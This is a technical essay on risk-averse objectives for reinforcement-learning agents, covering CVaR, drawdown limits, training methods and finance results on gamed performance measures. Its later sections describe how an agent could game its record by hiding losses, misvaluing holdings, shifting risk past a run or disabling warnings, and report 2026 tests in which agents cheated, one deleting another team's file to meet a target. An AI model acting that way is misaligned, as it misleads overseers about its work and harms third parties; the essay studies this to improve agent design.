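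Wilkinson replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that there are many exceptions, because risk-averse theories can still disagree with risk-neutral ones when the stakes are especially high, when few choices remain, when the options have equal expected value, and for some attitudes to risk. This is a good defence of CVaR. An agent that commits to the CVaR of a month's work will be nearly risk-neutral about thousands of small independent decisions, as it should be according to the many-copies argument, but will still be cautious about a single action that could dominate the month's total.

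### Which objectives violate independence

Expected return satisfies independence, and so does the expected value of any utility function. An objective that penalizes average maximum drawdown also satisfies it, because each run's penalty depends only on what happened in that run. Path dependence and time inconsistency are therefore separate problems. An agent with this objective has to remember its peak and its largest fall so far, but it never has a reason to abandon its plan.

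VaR, CVaR and conditional expected drawdown (CVaR applied to drawdowns) violate independence, as does a limit on the probability of ruin. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a plan's only risk of ruin is a 50% chance in a situation that arises in 10% of runs. The plan meets the limit at the start, but an agent that reapplies the limit in that situation must reject the plan.

A drawdown floor that must hold on every path causes no such reversal. A plan satisfies the floor if and only if each of its parts does, so the same actions remain permissible later, provided the agent remembers its peak. The floor does violate the continuity axiom, because under it no gain justifies even a tiny chance of a breach.

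### What can be optimized step by step

Most training methods rely on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and bases each choice only on the current state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which objectives this procedure can optimize exactly when there is no discounting and the agent has no extra record. Any such objective must have two properties:

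- Independence: the best action in one state must not depend on what could have happened in others.
- Translation: adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse a preference, since the agent cannot see what it has already earned.

Marthe and colleagues prove that the only continuous objectives with both the translation property and independence are expected return and exponential utility, the constant absolute risk aversion that Forethought recommends. CVaR and logarithmic utility each have only one of these properties. CVaR violates independence, and logarithmic utility lacks the translation property because it makes an agent bolder as its wealth grows.

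Under either of these two objectives, the agent makes the same choices whether it reapplies the objective, commits or nests. At Gagne and Dayan's fork, an agent with a = 0.5 accepts the gamble and one with a = 1 refuses it, and each would have made the same choice at the start. With discounting, this no longer holds for exponential utility unless the agent changes its risk aversion from step to step.

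In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution of future returns and not only the average. Marthe and colleagues show that this does not add to the objectives an agent can keep to, although some researchers had hoped it would. The distribution of future returns contains no information about what the agent has already earned.

A running record of past rewards does extend the list. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the record stock and update it by

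cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor. With stock in the state, distributional dynamic programming can optimize CVaR, any expected utility that meets mild conditions, and objectives such as keeping a total close to a set level. The designer can also choose the initial stock. In the video game Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues used it to tell a single trained agent which final score to aim for.

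The paper gives exact conditions for the method to work on runs of limited length, but only sufficient conditions for endless discounted runs, so the method's limits are less clear there. Dividing by the discount factor γ at each step may also be awkward in practice. With a discount of 1% per step, the stock after 1,000 steps includes the first reward multiplied by about 23,000.

### A popular shortcut that fails

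A record of past rewards can take any value, which makes learning harder. Many researchers have therefore tracked the tail level instead, since it always lies between 0 and 1. The basis is a correct theorem by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler about the CVaR of a fixed policy:

CVaR(α) = min over w of Σ w(s) × CVaR(αw(s)/p(s)) given s,

where p(s) is the probability that the next state is s. The weights w(s) add up to 1, and none may exceed p(s)/α. One can picture an opponent who shifts probability toward the bad states, and the tail level in each state changes to match.

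In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this into a method for finding policies, in which the agent learns the best action for every combination of state and tail level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method can return the wrong policy, however finely one divides the tail levels. In the theorem, the policy is fixed before the opponent chooses the weights, but the method lets the agent choose its actions afterwards and can therefore overestimate the CVaR.

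Suppose an agent enters a quiet state or a busy state with equal probability, and CVaR is its average reward over the worst 50% of outcomes. The quiet state gives a reward of 5. In the busy state, the agent can take a sure reward of 0 or a gamble that loses 10 with probability 25% and otherwise gains 10. The true CVaR is 0 if it takes the sure reward and 1.25 if it gambles. The method gives 2.5, which no policy can achieve.

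If the agent takes 0, the opponent puts all the weight on the busy state. The tail level there becomes 100%, and at that level the agent would rather gamble. If the agent gambles, the opponent puts a quarter of the weight on the busy state, the tail level there becomes 25%, and the agent would rather take 0. The method arrives at a weight of one half, which the opponent would not choose against either action. The two actions tie at the resulting tail level of 50%, so the method may return the worse one.

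Godbout and Durand trace the failures to this kind of conflict. The calculated value of a policy is correct only if some assignment of tail levels fits both the policy's actions and its actual worst runs. When none does, the calculated value is too high. They also describe a problem in which no single policy based on the tail level is best for every starting tail level, and advise designers to train a separate policy for each level they care about.

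Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms that inherit the error, and an application to planning for automated vehicles. Gagne and Dayan also used Chow's method for the committed agent in their grid, so that agent's policy may not be exactly optimal. The error does not affect their two-stage examples, which are simple enough to check by hand, or methods that track past rewards. Tracking the tail level does work for VaR, although VaR is the worse measure of risk in most other respects.

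### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it learns, because afterwards it can follow a fixed policy based on what it observes. But if the policy depends on past rewards, the agent must keep receiving rewards to keep its record up to date. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that researchers had overlooked this requirement.

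In one example of an agent with several goals, the score is the lower of two totals. The first step adds 4 to one total at random, and the agent then chooses which total gets another 4. An agent that sees the first reward always scores 4, while one that doesn't scores 2 on average.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards, but simply substituting its predictions for the real rewards fails. The model would predict that the first step adds 2 to each total, which is the average but never the actual result, and the agent would still choose wrongly half the time. If another route always adds 3 to both totals, an agent that won't see its rewards should take that route. The designer therefore has to train the agent with the predicted rewards from the beginning, so that it learns to act without the real ones.

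The same reasoning applies to CVaR. In the first section, an agent reached a CVaR of 0.75 by gambling only when its first reward was 0. If it cannot see that reward and assumes the average of 0.5, it always gambles, and its CVaR falls to 0.5.

A trading agent can easily meet this requirement because it can read its account balance at any time. The requirement is much harder to meet for an agent whose training rewards came from human graders or hidden tests, or for a robot trained with sensors that its owner doesn't have. An agent that keeps the record itself might also tamper with it, a problem covered in a later section. Policies for expected return, exponential utility without discounting, and nested CVaR have the considerable practical advantage of needing no running record.

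### Choosing between commitment and nesting

The choice depends first on who will judge the agent during the run. Commitment gives the better result over the whole run, but only if the agent can carry out its plan. An operator who checks the agent at the fork and applies CVaR at 10% will value the gamble at −2 and stop it, which reduces the plan's value from 0.7 to 0. Committed agents take their most surprising risks in runs that have already gone badly, when operators are most likely to intervene. Commitment seems right if the operator will judge only the month's total, but if the operator will reassess the agent every day with the same caution, the designer should train it for those daily reassessments.

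The designer also needs to know whether the agent will see its rewards after deployment and where its model of the world is likely to be wrong. A nested risk measure is favored if the model is slightly wrong at every step, while one badly understated risk is a reason to look at the tail of outcomes over the whole run.

Researchers could settle much of the rest by training committed and nested agents on the same long tasks, with tail levels set so that both earn the same on average, and comparing their worst runs. They could also show operators only the first part of each run and ask how often they would overrule each agent. The experiment should also include agents with exponential utility. If their worst runs were nearly as good as the committed agents', a designer would have little reason to accept either the extra record that commitment requires or the extreme caution of nesting.

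## What tail objectives cost in learning and performance

An agent trained on its worst runs may learn slowly because it learns nothing from most runs. Rare losses are also hard to estimate from a practical number of runs, and a cautious agent may earn less reward on average. These problems are easy to confuse. If an agent trained on CVaR earns little reward, caution may reduce reward in that task, or the training may have failed.

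The standard policy gradient for CVaR uses only the worst fraction α of each batch, so at a tail level of 5% a designer needs 20 times as many runs to get the same number of useful ones. Collecting more runs can make up for this shortage, but sometimes more runs don't help at all.

### Blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) used a small maze to show that maximizing CVaR can mean giving up expected return. The agent gets 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route passes a guard post. In 20% of runs a guard is there and deducts an exponentially distributed number of points with a mean of 32. Averaged over all runs, the guard deducts 6.4 points, which is less than the agent would lose from the extra steps of the long route, so the short route has the higher expected return.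 But in the worst 5% of runs on the short route, the guard deducts about 76 points on average, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at 5% should take the long route.

Standard CVaR training never found this policy. At first about 70% of runs took the short route and 10% the long one. The agent learned to avoid the guard, and by about the 15th batch of 400 runs, up to half of the runs reached the goal by the long route. None of these long-route runs was among the worst 20 in its batch, so the agent never learned from them. After about ten batches, the worst 20 were usually all runs that had reached neither the guard nor the goal, and each had a return of −32. The cutoff was also −32, so all the weights in the update were zero, and learning stopped.

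Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. It can happen whenever the worst fraction β of a policy's runs all have the same return and β is larger than α. The policy then changes only if a lucky batch contains so few of these runs that the cutoff rises above them. They prove that the probability of this happening at least once in n batches of N runs is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

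With α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, the probability of an escape is less than one in 10 million, even over a million batches. Larger batches make an escape less likely, because their results stay closer to the average.

The problem is especially relevant to agents whose runs are scored only as pass or fail. Suppose a coding agent scores 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and fails 30% of the time. Every run in the worst 5% scores 0, so those runs give standard CVaR training no learning signal. The CVaR stays at zero until fewer than 5% of runs fail, so cutting the failure rate to 20% would not change it.

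Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. They start training at a tail level of 100%, which is ordinary expected return, and gradually lower it to the target. They also make the simulator produce dangerous conditions more often than in reality. In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when they did both. When they only lowered the tail level gradually, the agent learned the short route first, and by the time it had reason to avoid the guard, it no longer tried the long one. When they only made dangerous conditions more frequent, the agent still didn't learn from its successful episodes.

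Another test in the same paper used a simulated car that had to follow an erratic driver, with the tail level set at 1%. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training, even when measured by CVaR. The combined method cut the average loss in the worst 1% of runs by 28% and avoided the rare collisions that occurred with ordinary training.

### Learning from every run

Greenberg and colleagues' method requires control over training conditions, which designers often lack. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids this requirement. Luo and colleagues observe that an agent often needs to be cautious only in a few situations. Their policy therefore combines a part trained for expected return, which can learn from every run, with a part trained for CVaR. A learned weight determines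 how often the agent uses each part in each state. In a similar maze, the agent relied on the cautious part mainly near the start, where the routes divide. However, Luo and colleagues gave the agent the best risk-neutral policy for the maze in advance.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every run but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. The cap serves as the target in the CVaR formula, so it should be the α-quantile of the best policy's returns. Designers rarely know that value, so the training program estimates it from recent batches. The paper also sets a minimum cap slightly above the CVaR of an agent that does nothing. With any cap above −32 in the guarded maze, a run that reached the goal by the long route would score higher than one that went nowhere, so the agent would have something to learn.

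*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (January 2026) supplements the standard update with a second one based on estimates of the quantiles that CVaR averages. These estimates use every run, so good runs also influence the policy. The study compared this method with the earlier methods on three tasks, with only 20 runs per batch. In the lunar-lander task, landing on the right adds a random amount to the return, and in the pendulum task, one region adds random amounts to the reward.

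| Training method | Maze | Lunar lander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR | failed | learned slowly | cautious, but learned slowly |
| Mixed policy | not tested | little better than standard | faster than standard |
| Return capping | high return, but not always by the long route | high return, less cautious | high return, but did not reliably avoid the random region |
| Quantile method | quickly learned the long route | highest CVaR, landed left almost every time | high return and cautious |

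Nobody has yet proved that the quantile updates lead to the best policy from any starting point, and these tasks are far smaller than a month of software work. For small problems, Muni and colleagues reuse data more extensively, with a program that uses each observed reward to update the estimates for every outstanding target at once.

These results suggest that most of the waste came from the standard algorithm, not from CVaR itself. A designer optimizing CVaR today has little reason to discard 95% of the runs.

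### How many runs it takes to see a rare loss

No training method can learn from a loss that is missing from the data. If an event occurs in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in m runs is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

An event that occurs in 5% of runs has only a 23% chance of appearing in a sample of five. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event with probability p at least once, one needs about 3/p runs, which is 59 for a 5% event, 299 for a 1% event and roughly 3,000 for a 0.1% event.

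Collecting many runs is no obstacle in a simple simulator. Greenberg and colleagues trained each maze agent on 100,000 runs, and the experiment took a few hours on one computer. But if a month-long run of a capable agent costs $1,000, 299 runs cost about $300,000 and 100,000 runs cost $100 million. Running copies in parallel saves time but not money, and each batch still takes a month unless the designer can simulate it faster.

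Measuring the risk of a loss also takes many more runs than seeing the loss once. Policy A from the first section has a mean of 5 and a CVaR of −40 at a tail level of 10%. In 100 runs, the number of losses falls between two and nine about 93% of the time. Within that range, the estimated mean lies between 1 and 8, and the estimated CVaR lies between −80 and −10. The typical error is ten times as large for CVaR, so estimating it as precisely as the mean takes 100 times as many runs. This is a good practical reason to prefer a moderate tail level over an extreme one.

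### Changing conditions and heavy tails

This arithmetic is too optimistic if conditions change. Suppose a developer updates an agent every month and observes 100 runs of each version. For 37% of versions, an event with a 1% chance per run never appears. The developer could combine data from several versions, but only by assuming that the updates left the risk unchanged. Changes in the outside world are even harder to handle. If a trading agent fails only in a market crash, 300 runs during a calm year provide almost no information about that failure, because they all took place in the same calm market.

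Training can also change which conditions are dangerous. A car that has learned to handle sudden braking may then have most of its accidents in turns. To catch such shifts, Greenberg and colleagues drew at least 20% of their simulated runs from the original conditions, even while focusing on the dangerous ones.

Heavy tails, in which very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore, are another difficulty. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(−1.5), so that a loss twice as large is about 2.8 times as rare. Half of the CVaR at 1% then comes from losses that occur in one run in 800. About 69% of 300-run samples contain none of these losses, so they miss half of the risk. The variance is also infinite, so the usual error bars are unreliable. The random penalties in the mazes follow exponential or normal distributions, which have much lighter tails, so success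 there is weak evidence that a method can handle heavy-tailed losses.

### What simulated disasters can repair

Importance sampling simulates rare events more often than they really occur, then weights each run to correct for the difference. Greenberg and colleagues used it for an agent that decides how many servers should handle users' requests. Each run lasts an hour, and a sudden peak in demand occurs about once in 72 hours. If the simulator included one peak in half of all runs, a hundred runs would contain about 50 peaks instead of one or two. Each run with a peak would get a weight of (1/72)/(1/2), or 1/36, and each run without one would get a weight of almost 2.

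They prove that sampling exactly from the worst fraction α would cut the variance of the CVaR update to at most α times its usual value, which would make up for the small number of runs that standard CVaR training uses. Real samplers only approximate this. Theirs, for example, could not produce exactly one peak per run, and they limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which biases the estimates somewhat.

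A tester could stage an outage or a corrupted backup for a software agent. If a corrupted backup occurs in 1% of ordinary runs, the tester would need about 3,000 of them to learn as much about the agent's response as 30 staged runs would show. But the tester still needs the true frequency to estimate the risk, and an error in the frequency causes a proportional error in the estimate. Staged disasters also cover only foreseen dangers, and an agent may respond differently to the real event.

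### What caution costs on average

The server experiment also gives the clearest comparison of average and worst-case results. The table shows costs relative to ordinary training. The figures for standard CVaR training follow from percentages that Greenberg and colleagues report.

| Training | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 1% of runs | Usual number of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 100 | 100 | 4 |
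| Standard CVaR | about 160 | about 67 | 8 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' method | 107 | 56 | 5 |

In the first two rows, standard CVaR training cut the worst costs by a third but raised the average cost by 60%. The third row shows that most of this increase came from poor training rather than caution. The agent from standard CVaR training kept eight servers running at all times, while the better agent normally ran one extra server and added more when demand rose.

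Few other studies measure this trade-off. In the lander and pendulum tasks, the random amounts average zero, so an agent gives up no average return by avoiding them. Luo and colleagues' mixed policy landed on the safer side more often than an ordinary agent and ended with a comparable return. This shows that an agent can learn caution, but the task was designed so that caution would sacrifice little return.

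Caution seems likely to reduce performance only slightly when the danger lies in a few recognizable situations, such as a guard post or a peak in demand, but it should reduce performance more when every gain requires exposure to loss. For instance, an investor whose wealth must stay above 80% of its peak gives up four fifths of the best long-run growth rate, and nested CVaR can make an agent refuse almost any risk.

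### When caution appeared to pay

In one small study, a risk-sensitive objective improved both average return and drawdown. Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to divide money among 110 South Korean exchange-traded funds. Recursive utility, a concept from asset-pricing theory, combines the current payoff at each step with the certainty equivalent of what follows. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount the agent would value as much as the uncertain future. At Chang's level of risk aversion, an equal chance of 80 or 120 has a certainty equivalent of about 91, which is below the average of 100.

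Chang trained and tested the agents on ten divisions of the data into an earlier and a later period. These are the average test results with PPO, the same training algorithm as in the coin-game experiments, and for portfolios chosen at random:

| Agent | Cumulative return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −6.5% | 12.3% | 1.2 |
| Recursive utility | 8.2% | 10.4% | 2.1 |
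| Random portfolios | −0.1% | 6.7% | 2.3 |

The ordinary agent lost money and did worse than random choice on all three measures, so it is a weak baseline. The recursive-utility agent earned more than random choice, but with larger drawdowns and a slightly lower Sharpe ratio. Chang trained each agent only once per division and left out trading costs, and returns varied by about 12 percentage points between divisions. The recursive-utility agent's return ranged from −26% to 67% when two training settings were changed.

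Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Several settings have a negative cumulative return and a positive ratio of annual return to maximum drawdown, although the two must have the same sign in any single test. Averaging over test periods of different lengths might explain this. The study is a reason to test recursive utility further, but it doesn't show that the benefits of caution generally outweigh its drawbacks.

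### Exploration and doing nothing

A cautious agent may avoid an unfamiliar action and so never discover that it is safe. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by making the agent optimistic while it learns. For an action the agent has tried n times, the algorithm moves a probability of c/√n from the worst outcomes to the best possible one, where c sets the strength of the optimism. With c = 1, it moves the probability of the worst 25% of outcomes for an action tried 16 times, but only the worst 1% for one tried 10,000 times. The agent then picks the action with the highest CVaR under these adjusted probabilities.

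In a diabetes simulator, optimistic exploration led to fewer training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar than exploring by sometimes acting at random. The share of such episodes fell from 11.2% to 4.2% for one simulated patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% for a second and from 3.3% to 1.7% for a third. The optimistic agent probably did less harm because it learned a safe policy sooner. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, so an agent that could cause irreversible damage should explore only in simulation. They did not compare it with an agent trained on expected return because they thought the difference in objectives would make the comparison uninformative. Their results therefore don't show how much return the agent gave up by being cautious.

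Training on the tail can also produce an agent that does very little. Luo and colleagues rewarded two simulated walking robots for moving away from their starting point in either direction, and made the rewards on one side very noisy. Standard CVaR training left both robots near the start, while the mixed policy moved them in the safe direction. But *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* omits these two tasks, because agents could get high returns while wandering near the start, which makes it hard to tell caution from failure. (A later section describes language-model agents that stopped acting in business simulations.)

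Comparing an agent with one that does nothing helps to show whether it has failed to learn its objective or the objective itself favors inaction. Mead and colleagues use a betting game in which a player starts with 16 tokens and has an 80% chance of winning each of six bets. A player who stakes everything each time ends with 268 tokens on average but with none in 74% of runs, so the CVaR at 20% is zero. Never betting gives a CVaR of 16, and staking one token each time raises it to about 16.8, so an agent that never bets at this tail level has failed to learn its objective. At a much smaller tail level, never betting can be the best policy, as Bäuerle and Ott found in a similar game. The designer should then reconsider the tail level, because training the agent for longer won't make it more useful.

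### Measuring the trade-off for long-running agents

None of these experiments involved an agent that works for weeks. A better test would use a simulated month of work, such as running an online shop, in which every outcome has a dollar value and disasters occur at known rates. Researchers would train copies of one language model on equal numbers of runs. Some copies would maximize expected return, with either the ordinary penalty for disasters or a larger one. Others would maximize a concave utility, or CVaR at tail levels of 50%, 20% and 5%, with a training method that uses every run. They would train each kind of agent several times, since a method that often fails is expensive even if its best agent is good.

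They could then test each agent on 400 new runs, half of them with a staged disaster that would normally occur in 1% of runs. If one agent mishandled 20% of the disasters and another 10%, 200 staged runs per agent would usually be enough to tell them apart. Without staging, each agent would need about 20,000 runs to encounter as many disasters. Some of the staged disasters should be of kinds absent from training.

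Repeating these experiments with more training would show whether any gap in average return between the CVaR agents and the others comes from difficulty in learning or from caution. If the CVaR agents earned less at first but caught up with more training, the gap would have been a learning problem. If the gap remained, it would be the return they give up for a better tail. If agents trained on expected return with a larger penalty had equally good worst runs and earned as much on average, designers would have little reason to train on CVaR.

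## How an agent can satisfy a risk measure while keeping the risk

Better training methods help an agent score well on a risk measure, but a good score doesn't always mean less risk. Reducing risk usually lowers return, so an agent that has to meet a risk limit has a reason to give up as little return as possible. Often the best way to do that is to keep the risk and move it into outcomes that the measure ignores.

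### Insuring the middling losses

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor behaves under a VaR limit. The investor maximizes the expected utility of final wealth subject to

P(final wealth ≥ L) ≥ 1 − α,

so wealth may end below the level L in at most a fraction α of cases. The investor can buy protection against any market outcome. Protection against a crash costs the most relative to its probability, because everyone is short of money in a crash.

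Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility starts with 100 and may end below 80 in at most 5% of cases. The outcome can be good, middling or worst. A contract that pays 1 only in the good outcome costs 0.64, while the same contract costs 0.225 for the middling outcome and 0.135 for the worst. The table gives the investor's best final wealth under different limits.

| Limit | Good (80%) | Middling (15%) | Worst (5%) |
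|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 67 | 37 |
| VaR: below 80 in at most 5% of cases | 121 | 80 | 36 |
| Expected loss below 80 costs at most 3 to insure | 116 | 80 | 58 |
| Never below 80 | 111 | 80 | 80 |

With no limit, this investor spends 80 on the good outcome, 15 on the middling one and 5 on the worst. To meet the VaR limit, the investor raises wealth in the middling outcome to 80, which costs 18 instead of 15. The investor takes the extra 3 from spending on the other two outcomes, so wealth in the worst outcome falls from 37 to 36.

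Basak and Shapiro prove that the investor leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, up to a total probability of exactly α, regardless of wealth or attitude to risk. In their numerical examples, losses in these outcomes are 1–10% larger than without the limit, so a regulator who imposed the limit to prevent disasters would make them slightly worse.

When wealth has fallen and it is unclear whether the investor will finish at L or far below it, the limit also leads the investor to hold more stock than they would without it, in the hope of getting back to L. Basak and Shapiro find the same pattern when the VaR limit is applied repeatedly over time. They also find that when many investors have such limits, this buying makes falling markets more volatile.

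A limit on the probability of ruin, P(τ ≤ n) ≤ δ, has the same form and probably the same weakness, although it covers the whole run and not only the end. Suppose two accidents would each ruin an agent in a different 5% of runs. One is a budget overrun that does $1,000 of damage and costs $10 to prevent. The other corrupts a customer's database, does $100,000 of damage and costs $200 to prevent. If δ is 5% and the customer's loss is not part of the reward, the agent will prevent the overrun and leave the database at risk.

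The agent would protect the database if that were the cheaper option. In financial markets, the worst outcomes are systematically the most expensive to insure against, but in software they may not be, since a backup can cost very little. An agent under a ruin limit may therefore prevent the worst accidents, but the limit gives it no reason to prioritize them.

### Limiting the expected loss

As a remedy, Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the average shortfall below L, weighted by the cost of insuring each outcome. In the table, the VaR investor's shortfall of 44 in the worst outcome would cost about 6 to insure. A limit of 3 forces the investor to buy partial protection, which raises final wealth in that outcome from 36 to 58. They prove that an investor with this kind of limit never has less wealth in the worst outcomes than an investor without one, and never puts a larger share of wealth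 in stocks.

The benefit of limiting expected loss instead of VaR depends on the investor. In many of the paper's examples, losses in the worst outcomes are two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the expected-loss limit. For a fairly cautious investor with a three-month horizon, these losses are nearly equal under both limits, because such an investor takes few large risks anyway.

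The quantity being limited closely resembles the average shortfall below a target in the CVaR formula, so the result is also an argument for CVaR over both VaR and a ruin limit. But because the limit applies only to the average, an agent could still accept a tiny chance of an enormous loss if it cut smaller losses to compensate.

### A false record of steady gains

Even a measure that counts the size of every loss is of little use before the losses happen. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how easily a fund manager with no skill can produce an excellent record.

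Suppose a manager runs a fund of 100 and the interest rate is zero. The manager sells 110 contracts, each of which pays 1 if an event with probability 1/11 happens within a year. At the fair price of 1/11 each, the contracts bring in 10, so the fund now holds 110, exactly enough to pay every contract. The fund gains 10% if the event doesn't happen and loses everything if it does, so its expected gain is zero.

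A manager who repeats this bet every year has a (10/11)⁵, or 62%, chance of surviving five years. If the fund survives, it grows from 100 to 161 without a losing year, so its maximum drawdown is zero. Its one-year VaR at a tail level of 10% is also excellent, even when calculated from the bet's true odds, because the chance of collapse is only 9.1%. The true one-year CVaR at 10% is a loss of 90%, but an estimate from the surviving fund's record would be a gain of 10%.

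Foster and Young's theorem covers any series of returns. Let x₁, x₂, …, x_T be the factors, each at least 1, by which a fund outgrows a benchmark in successive years. A manager with no skill can produce this series with probability

1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

The proof uses the same contracts, with the number sold each year chosen to give the desired gain. The theorem also implies that if a fee contract never requires the manager to pay anything back, the ratio of expected fees to the fund's expected final value is at least as high for the unskilled manager as for an expert who produces the series with certainty. For example, an unskilled manager has a 74% chance of faking ten years of beating the benchmark by 3% a year, and so can expect at least 74% of the expert's fees despite adding no value.

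Withholding the manager's fee until the end of the ten years doesn't solve the problem, because the fake still pays off 74% of the time. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't deter them either, because the bet is fair and costs them nothing on average.

If managers must put down a deposit that they forfeit when the fund collapses, any deposit large enough to keep out risk-neutral mimics also keeps out experts. Suppose the deposit is 100 and the record to match is five years at 10%. An expert could have turned that 100 into 161, so would not accept a fee below 61. A mimic has a 62% chance of earning the fee and otherwise loses the deposit, so also breaks even at a fee of 61.

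Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, extend the argument to postponed bonuses and to clawbacks, which let investors recover fees already paid. They conclude that these reforms fail unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. Anyone who saw the 110 contracts would know that a single event could empty the fund, even if its record was good.

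Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, found a way around the result. Their scheme pools competing managers' deposits and redistributes them by performance, so that experts receive the deposits of managers who fail. This compensates the experts for tying up their money, but it works only if no investment can more than double in one period. Lagziel and Lehrer say the scheme could work but do not recommend it.

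An AI agent could learn a policy like the mimic's without intending to deceive anyone. If the bet gains 10% a year until it fails, it fails in only 0.8% of one-month runs, so there is about a 45% chance that a batch of 100 runs contains no collapse to learn from.

### A score that trading cannot inflate

The Sharpe ratio, which rewards steady gains, is also easy to game. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the strategy that maximizes the ratio without any investment skill. The strategy sells protection against crashes and gives up the largest gains, which produces steady, modest profits and an occasional large loss. After a poor start, it borrows to take more risk. The paper's example is a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry and apparently sold crash protection. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million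 in the fund.

In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, the same researchers found that a score managers cannot game exists under certain conditions, which Rácz (2019) sets out in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*. The score must be a single number that depends on percentage returns, not on the size of the fund, and it must be consistent with standard theories of market prices. Most importantly, a manager without special information must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from a benchmark, such as a stock index, but a manager with such information must be able to.

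A score that meets these conditions rises with every return, is concave, and adds up separate contributions from each period. It also has to use a power function. With one-year periods, it is

score = (1/(1 − ρ)) × ln(average of gₜ^(1−ρ)),

where gₜ is the fund's growth factor in year t divided by that of a safe asset, and ρ, usually between 2 and 4, sets how heavily the score penalizes losses. This is the average of a concave utility, converted into a yearly return.

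Suppose a fund gains 10% in five years out of six and loses half its value in the other, while a safe asset returns zero. The fund's average yearly return is also zero, but its score with ρ = 3 is −15%. Holding the safe asset would score zero, so the manager has lowered the score by taking a risk that earned nothing on average.

The guarantee applies to the expected score, not to every record. A mimic whose fund has gained 10% a year and hasn't yet collapsed still scores 9.5%. Foster and Young prove that no fee contract is safe from gaming. Such a score can still exist partly because a single total loss lowers it without limit, whereas a manager can never lose more than the deposit.

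The method also needs a benchmark that is the best choice for someone with no special information. A stock index may work for a fund manager, but nothing similar exists for an agent that writes software or does research.

The formula implies that managers can also raise the score by falsely reporting smoother returns, although Rácz writes that they can't. A fund that gains 20% and then loses 10% scores 1.8% with ρ = 3. If its manager instead reports two gains of 3.9%, which lead to the same final value, the score rises to 3.8%. This kind of smoothing raises any concave score.

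Unusually smooth returns can be a warning sign. Rácz describes a "doubt ratio" that is extremely high when a fund's gains are large compared with their reported variation. In an earlier study, 34 hedge funds, about 2% of the sample, had extreme values, and other statistical tests flagged 80% of those funds as suspicious.

### What an agent could do to its record

An agent that assesses the value of its own work could game a risk measure in similar ways. The methods below are inferences from finance, and researchers have not observed them in agents trained on drawdown.

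The simplest way is to delay recognizing a loss. Suppose an agent has 100, its highest value so far, and a drawdown floor at 80% of its peak. It puts 20 into a venture and loses all of it, but keeps recording the venture at its purchase price. Its recorded value is still 100, so it appears to have 20 left to risk, although its true value has already reached the floor. If it loses another 20 in the same way, its true value is 60 and its recorded drawdown is still zero.

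An agent can also keep its recorded peak low by undervaluing its holdings. The peaked path from the first section goes from 100 to 150 to 110. If the agent records 105 instead of 150, its record is identical to that of the steady path. When the holdings are hard to value and several estimates are defensible, the agent doesn't need to invent a number. It can pick a low estimate when things go well and a high one when they go badly.

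Restarting has a similar effect. Many hedge funds charge performance fees only on gains above the fund's past peak. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, gives the example of an investor who puts 100 into a fund that falls to 80 and closes. The investor moves the 80 to a new fund, which brings it back to 100 and charges a fee of 4, although the investor has gained nothing overall. An agent also gets a fresh start if its recorded peak is erased after each run, as with the resets described in the section on drawdown.

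An agent can also satisfy a risk measure by shifting losses to someone else or past the end of the run. An agent that sells a one-year contract in the last week of a month-long run records the payment and leaves the risk to its successor. A coding agent could also leave risk behind by switching off a warning that would have interrupted its work. Expected return has the same weakness unless the designer subtracts the cost of open commitments at the end of the run.

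### Evidence from 2026 that agents game their scores

Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of these tests, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store met its target by deleting a large file that another team was still using, which shifted the loss to that team.

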